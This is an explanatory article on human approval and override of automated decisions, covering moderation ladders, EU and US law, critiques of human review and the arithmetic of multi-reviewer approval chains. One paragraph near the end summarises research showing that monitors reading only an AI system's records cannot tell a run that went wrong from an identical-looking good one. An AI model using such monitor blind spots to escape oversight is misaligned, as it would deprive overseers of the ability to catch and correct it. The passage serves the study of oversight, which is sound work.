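# Human Approval and Override of Automated Decisions: How They Work and Whether They Work

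## How graduated responses, approval levels and overrides are arranged

Many organisations use software to classify people, messages or transactions and then act on the result, such as when a bank's fraud system freezes a payment or a social platform closes an account. Human approval means that a person has to agree before the action takes effect, and override means that a person can change it.

Most of these arrangements have the same parts. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) flags cases for possible intervention. In a graduated response, the organisation ranks its interventions from mild to severe, and stronger evidence or repeated flags lead to a more severe one. Some interventions have an approval level, a point at which a named person must agree. Escalation means passing a case to a higher approval level or to a more severe intervention. An override is a human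 decision that replaces the system's classification or the intervention it recommended.

### One message on an invented platform

Suppose a platform screens its users' messages for threats of violence. Its classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for each message, higher where the text resembles messages that staff have labelled as threats in the past. The score is not the chance that somebody will get hurt. If the engineers have calibrated it well, a score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten messages with that score would count as threats under the platform's own labels. The managers have set the ladder like this:

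| Step | What triggers it | Who must agree | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Score below 0.60 | Nobody | Only if another user complains |
| Warning to the sender | 0.60 up to 0.75 | Nobody | Auditors read a monthly sample |
| Restriction: no messages to strangers for a week | 0.75 up to 0.90, or a third warning in 30 days | One moderator, to keep it in force | Within 24 hours after it starts |
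| Suspension of the account | 0.90 and above | One moderator | Before it starts |
| Report to police | A moderator's proposal; no score is enough | A senior investigator, then the head of safety | Before the report goes out |

Suppose one user writes to another, "I know where you park. Friday you're finished." The system scores the message 0.93, holds it back, recommends suspension and puts the case in a moderator's queue. The moderator opens the thread. If the previous forty messages show two colleagues trading insults about a five-a-side match on Friday, the flag was a false positive, a case flagged although the thing looked for is absent. She then makes a downward override, from suspension to no action. If the recipient has already blocked this sender twice, under two older accounts, she proposes a police report. This is an upward override, because it makes the response more severe than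 the system recommended. The message is the same in both cases, so she needs the rest of the thread to tell them apart, and she can use it only if the designers of her screen chose to show it.

The cut-offs matter as much as the people. If the managers lower the suspension threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, moderators will see some real threats that would otherwise have drawn only a restriction, but also many more jokes. Real threats are rare among messages, so even a good classifier can produce mostly false positives. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar cut-off, for flagging outputs that lack support in reference documents, in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of language models. They call the choice of threshold an accountability decision as well as a technical one, and want it justified in writing. That seems right for threats too, because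 whoever sets the threshold is judging how serious a missed threat is relative to a wrongful suspension.

Real ladders look much like the invented one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, who may be planning violence. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers read it in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. A small subset goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A banned user can appeal to have the ban reviewed and reversed.

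The threshold for contacting the police is defined in words here, and colleagues can interpret them differently. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen OpenAI employees examined one user's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the employees who had read the messages did not have final approval. The company's leaders banned the account but decided that the case did not meet the standard for contacting the police. The user later became the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia.

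The wording of a threshold can also change. OpenAI's earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, set the threshold for police referral at "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" and excluded self-harm cases. By April 2026, OpenAI had added that its criteria are flexible, since a user may never state a target, means and timing. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year at the time of an internal dispute in summer 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in a single quarter. A lower threshold would explain much of that rise, and Mint also reports OpenAI's statement that it would refer the British Columbia account today. More users or better detection would also increase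 the number. OpenAI gave no baseline with its figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed. The company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

### When the person acts, and what silence means

On the invented platform, a moderator approves a suspension before it starts but reviews a restriction only after it has begun. Prior approval protects innocent users from wrongful suspension, but it takes time, and the platform must either show the message or hold it back while it waits. Holding it back is an intervention that nobody has approved. Reviewing afterwards lets the platform act quickly, but a wrongly restricted user stays restricted until somebody reverses the mistake.

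A designer can also have a person watch the system as it runs, with the power to stop it. During a riot, for example, a supervisor might follow a live display of restrictions and halt them if they start to affect people who are posting warnings to their neighbours. One supervisor can cover thousands of cases this way, provided she notices the problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outcomes and retrains or redesigns the system. The monthly sample of warnings is systemic oversight. It doesn't help a user who has already received an unwarranted warning, but it may lead the managers to move the 0.60 threshold.

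Then there is the moderator who never gets to the case. Say the queue is long and 24 hours pass without a decision on a suspension. The designer has to choose what her silence means:

- Approval: the suspension takes effect. A backlog then turns the approval level into full automation, on exactly the nights when the most flags come in.
- Refusal: the case closes in the user's favour and the flag no longer counts against him. A backlog now lets real threats through.
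- Expiry: the recommendation lapses with no finding either way. The flag stays in the account's history and can still count towards a later step.

None of these options is right for every step. Treating silence as approval is tolerable for a warning but hard to defend for a police report. The log should record requests that expired without an answer separately from decisions, or an auditor will later count unread cases as approved.

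### Who may override, and in which direction

Moderators who may only override downwards can correct false positives but cannot act on a threat that the classifier scored too low. If they may only override upwards, they can make a response more severe but not more lenient. Allowing both gives them the most room to correct the system's errors, but also to introduce their own.

Organisations often require the moderator to type a reason or get her supervisor's consent before overriding the classifier. A block that she cannot override alone is called a hard stop. Engineers can learn from the reasons where the classifier fails. But if approving takes one click and overriding takes a written explanation and a talk with her supervisor, a tired moderator has a motive to approve regardless of the message. Asking for a reason on a random share of approvals would reduce this difference in effort somewhat.

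Different people can also hold the right to override. On the invented platform, the moderator can override suspensions and the head of safety can override police reports. For the mildest response, a warning, the affected user can hold the right. The warning might read "This looks like a threat. Send anyway?", and the sender decides. No platform would let users override their own suspensions, so for more severe responses they have to appeal and somebody else decides.

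Policies often leave all of this open. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature they reviewed invokes human oversight without stating who reviews decisions, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the success of human oversight depends on how it is designed, that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat. If a moderator's screen hides the earlier messages, she will approve the five-a-side player's suspension, and the record will name her as the person who approved it.

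### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on this division of labour long before content moderation existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what humans do better and what machines do better, so that designers could assign tasks accordingly. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, replaced the two lists with a scale of ten levels. At level one the person does everything. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it carries out the action unless the person stops it within a set time, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level ten it acts alone and informs the person only if the program determines that it should.

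The invented ladder fits this scale fairly well. Suspension is at level five and restriction is at level seven. If the managers decided to treat a moderator's silence as approval, suspension would move to level six, even if her screen stayed the same.

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. It proposes that designers set the degree of automation separately for each function, judging each setting first by its effects on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, and loss of skill. Control over a decision matters less when another person or a program controls which cases reach the reviewer. On the invented platform, software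 does all the gathering and scoring. The moderator has a real say over suspensions, but she never sees messages that scored below 0.60, so the classifier has already settled most cases before she starts.

In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) go further and call the two-column approach a trap for regulators. A regulator sees that machines are consistent and people are flexible, puts a person next to the machine, and expects the best of both. The result is a hybrid system with its own problems.

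### What the human step is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can have, and they want lawmakers to say which one they mean. Five matter most for approval and override. In the corrective role, the person catches errors and fits a general rule to an unusual case, such as the football insult. In the resilience role, she takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions. In the justificatory role, she gives reasons for the decision. In the dignitary role, she protects the affected person's dignity by ensuring that a human being has considered the case. In the accountability role, she answers for the result.

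A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the head of safety signs every police report after ten seconds with the summary page, the company has an answerable executive, but she won't catch any errors. A telephone appeal to a patient listener may do much for a suspended user's dignity and still come a week too late to save his livelihood. A statistical audit can improve the classifier for everybody without any affected person speaking to anyone. Arguments over whether "human oversight works" often go wrong because one side means correction and the other means accountability.

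Automation bias is a particular obstacle to the corrective role. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, despite other evidence to the contrary. The moderator shows it by reading the football messages but still approving the suspension because of the 0.93 score. So does a colleague who closes a frightened complaint about a user because the classifier never flagged him. Rubber-stamping, by contrast, is approving recommendations without examining them, so that the approval could not have changed the outcome. A reviewer with automation bias may have read everything, so more reading time alone would not help her.

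### How to tell whether the human step works

All these arrangements should be judged by whether the human step improves outcomes or only documents them. Gaube and colleagues include the same test in their definition of oversight, judging it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also warn that a bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

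The most common measure is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people change. It is cheap, since the log already contains it, and it is easy to misread. Take two platforms whose moderators each review 1,000 recommendations to suspend an account:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 300 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Overrides that were right | 25 | 25 |
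| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Override accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 83% | 8% |
| Wrongful suspensions that remain | 5 | 275 |

A platform with a good classifier and attentive moderators can have the same low override rate as one with a poor classifier and moderators who approve nearly everything. A low rate can mean that there was little to correct or that moderators were not checking. Override accuracy, the share of overrides that turn out to be right, does not distinguish the two platforms either, because it excludes the errors that moderators left unchanged.

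To find those, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. One method is to place seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong, in the review queue and see whether reviewers catch them. With 60 seeded errors, Platform A's moderators should catch about 50 and Platform B's about 5. However, obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers perform, staff may learn to recognise the seeded errors, and the platform must make sure that a mistaken approval never reaches a real user. Review time is a cruder check. A moderator who approves after four seconds has not read forty messages, but a four-minute review is little evidence that she considered them carefully.

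Reviewers cannot always tell whether a decision was right. A second panel can decide whether a message broke the platform's rules, but not whether the sender would have attacked anyone. A suspension or a visit from the police may change what he does next, so if no attack follows, the case could be either a false positive or a prevented attack. The most direct evidence therefore comes from comparing similar cases with and without the human step, but organisations seldom keep records that allow this.

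## What laws require of the human reviewer

Most laws that require human review specify what the reviewer must be able to do, and sometimes what qualifications she needs. Few require evidence that the review improves outcomes. The protection these laws give depends on whether the reviewer has the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it and enough time, and on whether anyone can later prove that she really reviewed the case.

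### The EU AI Act

The longest list is in the EU's AI Act. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, for instance software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

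- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A provider could meet every item and still sell the system to an employer whose staff never override anything. The employer, whom the Act calls the deployer, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of labour, arguing that automation bias also comes from design and context, which the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address. A provider can add a stop button, but it cannot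 shorten the reviewers' queue or make their manager tolerate overrides.

The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual mentions the bias. It is harder to check whether a reviewer had it in mind when she approved a particular case, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) finds no clear standard for deciding when overseers recognise it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that company teams tend to point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight.

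The Act requires a second reviewer for one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as a face on a street camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The wording leaves open whether one reviewer may see the other's answer first. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so more uses could be exempt than covered.

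None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and migration
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

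Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards appear. It adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though a stricter rule applies to systems for public authorities. Many reviewers may therefore work for years with software whose makers were not required to design it for oversight.

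EU-wide guidance on these requirements is unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has promised later guidelines on the requirements. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to Article 14. A European standard on human oversight is also in draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of public comment. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as meant primarily for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard may therefore help providers more than the managers who set a reviewer's workload.

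### When a nominal reviewer does not count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the affected person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

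A company that has a person step in before the decision is made may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR altogether. Under the AI Act, by contrast, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines.

European regulators saw the incentive to add a reviewer in name only. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise rejected oversight in which a human has merely "rubber-stamped" a decision. Both want a reviewer who has the competence and authority to override the system, and who weighs its recommendation alongside all other information. They also warn that a decision may count as solely automated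 if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement alone is a poor test, since even the attentive moderators of Platform A in the earlier example could fail it.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed another gap in December 2023, when its SCHUFA judgment held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank took the decisions. Had the Court agreed, only the bank would have been answerable, and it could not explain the score. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court set no percentage for "strongly",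 so it remains uncertain how much independent thought a loan officer must contribute before the score no longer counts as the decision.

The UK Parliament wrote the regulators' test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than before, provided that organisations inform the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter ban still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

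### Complaints and insurance denials

Other laws require a person only when someone objects to a decision or could be harmed by it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may suspend an account automatically, but Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the user's complaint, which may not be made solely by automated means. The five-a-side player from the earlier example could therefore have his account suspended automatically and would be entitled to human involvement only after complaining.

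Some US states require a person to review certain decisions before they can cause harm. California's SB 1120, in effect since 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny a treatment as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither state requires a clinician to review approvals, which makes sense because a mistaken approval rarely harms the patient.

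| Law | Authority | Competence | Time | Proof of a real review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can override, reverse and stop | Competence and training | No minimum | System logs; for remote biometric matches, the identity of the verifiers |
| GDPR, Article 22, with guidance | Must be able to change the decision | Required by the guidance | No minimum | A record of human involvement in the impact assessment |
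| UK Act of 2025 | Affected person can obtain intervention | Not defined | No minimum | No specific record |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Must reverse if the complaint gives sufficient grounds | "Appropriately qualified" | "Timely", no minimum | Reasons to the user; published counts of complaints and reversals |
| California SB 1120 | Only a clinician may deny | Licensed and competent in the issue | Deadlines for the insurer, no minimum | Regulator can inspect the software |
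| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director decides | Medical director | No minimum | No specific record |

The laws generally require reviewers to have authority and competence, but none sets a minimum time for a review, and the existing deadlines push reviewers to go faster. They also require little proof that reviewers examined the case. A log with two verifiers' names shows who was responsible, but the verifiers may have approved the match without looking at the photograph. The counts under the Digital Services Act are more informative because they show how often a review changed the result, though they leave out people who never complained.

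### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, a scholar of government algorithms, surveyed 41 policy documents on public-sector systems, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they roughly mean that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and considers all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

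Green first claims that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Reviewers defer to wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and he finds that explaining an algorithm's output often makes people trust it more, even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies are also inconsistent when they adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green's claim is about the general pattern, since he also cites a child-welfare office where workers overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

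Green's second claim is that requiring a reviewer legitimises systems that agencies should not use at all. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

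The reviewer can also take the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, since they chose to use it.

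He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- Little discretion and a trustworthy algorithm: mostly or wholly automated decisions.
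- Much discretion and an untrustworthy algorithm: people alone decide.
- The two mixed cases: people decide by default, and the algorithm comes in only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

Developers would test the person and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. They would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Green bases this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

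The demand for evidence seems right, and in 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests before deployment. He also proposes improving or abandoning a system that needs many overrides, but this works less well for rare cases. Engineers can get a classifier to mistake fewer football jokes for threats, but they cannot foresee every joke. The council is also a level of approval, and busy councillors can approve a long technical report without examining it.

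### The case for individual review

People who defend individual review usually appeal to dignity, accountability and the affected person's ability to challenge the decision. None of these depends entirely on reviewers being more accurate than the algorithm. Green partly agrees. Citing the computer scientist Reuben Binns, he accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and he notes that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

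Contestability is the strongest of these grounds. Suppose an agency's tests show that 4% of its benefit refusals are wrong. A refused claimant still doesn't know whether hers is one of them. She may have a letter from her landlord that the system never received, and she needs somebody who can read it and change the result. Better testing before deployment would not give her that. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that by the time they get one the harm may be done. This is a reason to review serious decisions before they take effect and to make appeals easy, but it does not show that the claimant would be better off without a reviewer.

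The accountability argument is weaker. A named reviewer is easy to find after a mistake, but, as in Detroit, blaming her can protect the people who bought the system. Human review respects a claimant's dignity only if the reviewer can change the decision in response to what the claimant says.

### The conditions set by the European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a position between the two camps. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) agrees with Green that human oversight cannot rescue a defective or unlawful system, and it too wants institutional review before deployment. But it keeps the individual reviewer and asks what she would need. It starts from twelve assumptions that it considers flawed:

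| Subject | What designers and lawmakers wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will stay within the conditions it was built for; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People and systems together | Automation leaves human judgment unaffected; a supervised decision is not automated; reviewers have real authority; a person plus a machine works better; reviewers have adequate tools to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a system's defects |
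| The reviewers | They know what to do; they are able to do it; they have fitting intentions |

Advisers in Poland's job centres had the formal power to override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so their advisers had this power only on paper. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the EDPS paper disclaims any legal interpretation.

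A 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues gives four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the first two fairly well and the third in part. Intentions are harder to legislate for. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff could override the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review. An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre found that professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

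Organisations should give reviewers more time for harder judgments. Deciding whether a photograph shows a traffic offence, for example, takes longer than deciding whether it shows a driver. Organisations should also train reviewers on cases in which the system failed, and protect them from reprisals for overriding it. Where time permits, reviewers can record their own view before seeing the system's output. For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or, to avoid being biased by it, judges the case without knowing the first decision.

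The EDPS also wants regular external audits and standard measures of how well oversight performs. One of its examples is Threat Image Projection in airport security, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. An employer who used seeded errors like these to test reviewers of loan or benefit decisions would have a record to show an inspector of how many errors were missed and which reviewers missed them.

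## What theory predicts about reviewers and chains of approval

An employer can seed errors to measure what share of wrong recommendations a reviewer catches, and can also record what share of correct ones she changes. The employer can then roughly predict what a chain of approval will do from those two rates and the base rate (how common the thing being screened for is among all the cases).

### Rare threats and many false flags

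Suppose the platform from the earlier example screens 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who are threatening somebody. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 90 correct flags and 9,999 false positives, so only 0.9% of the 10,089 flags are correct, even though the classifier classifies 99% of all accounts correctly. This happens because 1% of the innocent users is still far more people than everyone making threats.

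A moderator now reads every flag and decides whether to approve the suspension. She approves 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, so she suspends 81 real threats and about 500 innocent users. She spares about 9,500 innocent users and lets nine threats through, but 86% of the users she suspends are innocent. An auditor who saw only that figure might accuse her of rubber-stamping, though she rejects 95% of the false flags.

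### Requiring a second approval

Suppose a suspension also needs the consent of a supervisor, who has the same error rates as the moderator and errs independently of her. Both would approve suspension for about 73 real threats and 25 false positives, so three in four suspensions would now be right. The managers could instead let either person suspend an account alone, with the supervisor reviewing whatever the moderator dismissed. Both would dismiss a flagged threat only once in a hundred times, so they would catch 89 of the 90 threats, but they would also suspend 975 innocent users.

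| Rule | Real threats acted on | Innocent users suspended | Hours, at three minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Moderator alone | 81 | 500 | 504 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 73 | 25 | 534 |
| Both must agree, supervisor always agrees | 81 | 500 | 534 |
| Either can suspend | 89 | 975 | 980 |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares two kinds of organisation that accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus accept it in turn. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can still go ahead at the other. If a single screener accepts a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The polyarchy's probability is higher by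 2*p*(1 − *p*) for both good and bad projects.

On the platform, a "project" is a suspension. Requiring both reviewers to consent reduces wrongful suspensions but increases missed threats, and letting either one suspend alone does the opposite. Neither rule reduces both errors as long as the reviewers' strictness doesn't change.

The two rules differ only in what happens when the moderator and the supervisor disagree, which Sah and Stiglitz call a mixed review. Here, 16 real threats and 950 false positives would get mixed reviews. Suspending in all these cases makes sense only if a missed threat is more than about 59 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The better rule depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the flags were real and both errors equally bad, it would be better to let either person suspend alone, because these reviewers are more likely to dismiss a real threat (10%) than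 to approve a false one (5%).

Each additional approver also achieves less. The moderator spares about 1,055 innocent users for every threat she lets through, and the supervisor spares 59. A third approver with the same rates would spare three. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the best number of approvers from this trade-off and the cost of each evaluation. On the invented platform, a police report already passes through three people. With the rates above, the third person is worth having only if a missed threat is less than about three times as bad as sending the police to an innocent person.

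### Errors that reviewers share

The supervisor removes 475 wrongful suspensions only because his mistakes are independent of the moderator's. If he always agrees with her, his review changes no decisions. If he copies her half the time and judges independently otherwise, the pair act on 77 threats and wrongly suspend 262 users, ten times as many as two independent reviewers would.

Hiding the moderator's verdict from the supervisor stops him copying her, but it does not make their errors independent. Suppose that for 400 of the 500 innocent users she approved for suspension, the evidence that they were joking was in voice calls that the platform does not store. The supervisor reads the same threads and approves the same 400. Each still approves only 5% of false flags, but his review now prevents about a fifth of the wrongful suspensions, instead of the 95% it would prevent if their errors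 were independent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a version of this for automated monitors that check whether an AI system has kept to its goal. If two runs of the system leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. They compare this to reading a bibliography, where a reader can't tell a real entry from a well-made invented one without searching the literature. Unlike these monitors, people bring their own knowledge, but a supervisor who telephones the recipient of the message will usually add more than one who rereads it.

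Recorded decisions suggest that this overlap is large and that cases which mislead software often mislead people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It paired recorded answers from people who had not seen the AI's answer, using ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. The second person was right in 71% of cases when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but in only 47% when the AI was wrong and the first person right.

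In all ten datasets, the procedure was still more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tie-breakers' readiness to confirm its answers helped more often than it hurt. Independent judgment is therefore worth paying for, but managers shouldn't expect the reduction from 500 wrongful suspensions to 25.

Incentives can also make reviewers' errors correlated. If the platform dismisses staff who miss a threat but never penalises a wrongful suspension, the moderator and the supervisor will both approve doubtful suspensions. They have another reason to approve if they must each write a report whenever they reject a recommendation.

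### Review capacity

At three minutes a flag, the moderator's work takes 504 hours. If the platform runs the screening weekly and each person reads for 35 hours a week, it needs 14 or 15 moderators. The supervisor adds only 29 hours because he reads only the 581 flags the moderator approved. Letting either person suspend takes far more time, because the supervisor must also read the 9,508 flags the moderator dismissed.

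With five moderators instead of 15, each flag gets about one minute. The managers can accept hurried reading, let most flags expire unread, or send fewer flags. Suppose they raise the classifier's cut-off so that it catches 80 threats and produces 2,835 false positives. Reading these flags at three minutes each takes 146 hours. If one moderator reviews each flag with the same rates as before, the result is 72 real threats caught and 142 wrongful suspensions. This catches about as many threats as using two approvers and takes roughly a quarter of the hours, but it produces nearly six times as many wrongful suspensions. Giving one moderator three minutes per flag may therefore be better than adding a second approver if both would otherwise have to skim.

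Capacity also limits upward overrides. The ten threats the classifier missed are among 989,911 unflagged accounts. Reading all of these accounts would take almost 50,000 hours, and a moderator who wrongly approved suspension for 5% of the innocent ones would suspend another 49,495 users. In practice, a person looks at an unflagged account only after somebody complains.

Li and colleagues calculate how many steps software can take between checks during a long task. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps are all correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. With 95% reliability per step, a check is due after at most 13 steps to keep at least a 50% chance that every step since the last check is correct. They also call for a check before any irreversible action.

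### When an override helps

Almost all the flags that reach the moderator are wrong, so she has plenty to correct. Many reviewers are in the opposite position and check a system that is usually right. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct ones she wrongly changes. If each case has only two possible answers, her review changes accuracy by

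*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

If 5% of 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims are wrong (*e* = 5%), a reviewer who catches half of the errors (*c* = 50%) corrects 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations. If she also changes 5% of the 950 correct ones (*f* = 5%), she introduces 47 or 48 new errors. Her review therefore lowers accuracy by 2.25 points, from 95% to 92.75%.

Her overrides raise accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. This becomes harder as the machine improves:

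| Machine error rate | *c* must be more than | If she catches half the errors, *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times *f* | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 times *f* | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 times *f* | 0.5% |

A better machine leaves its reviewer fewer mistakes to find, more correct answers to change wrongly, and less practice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the problem with a fictional tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors whose own diagnoses are right 80% of the time. If there are two possible diagnoses and a doctor always replaces the tool's answer with her own, accuracy drops to 80%. To improve on the tool, she has to know when her judgment is better. If she corrects 80% of its errors, accuracy rises only if she changes fewer than 9% of its correct answers.

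The same test can be stated in terms of override accuracy. With two possible answers, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and in the benefits example only about 34% are. If both kinds of error matter equally, this threshold can also be applied to the judges and officers whose override accuracy researchers have measured. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can also be effective in a less demanding way, for example when a person takes over after the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A reviewer kept for such emergencies should probably not change routine recommendations.

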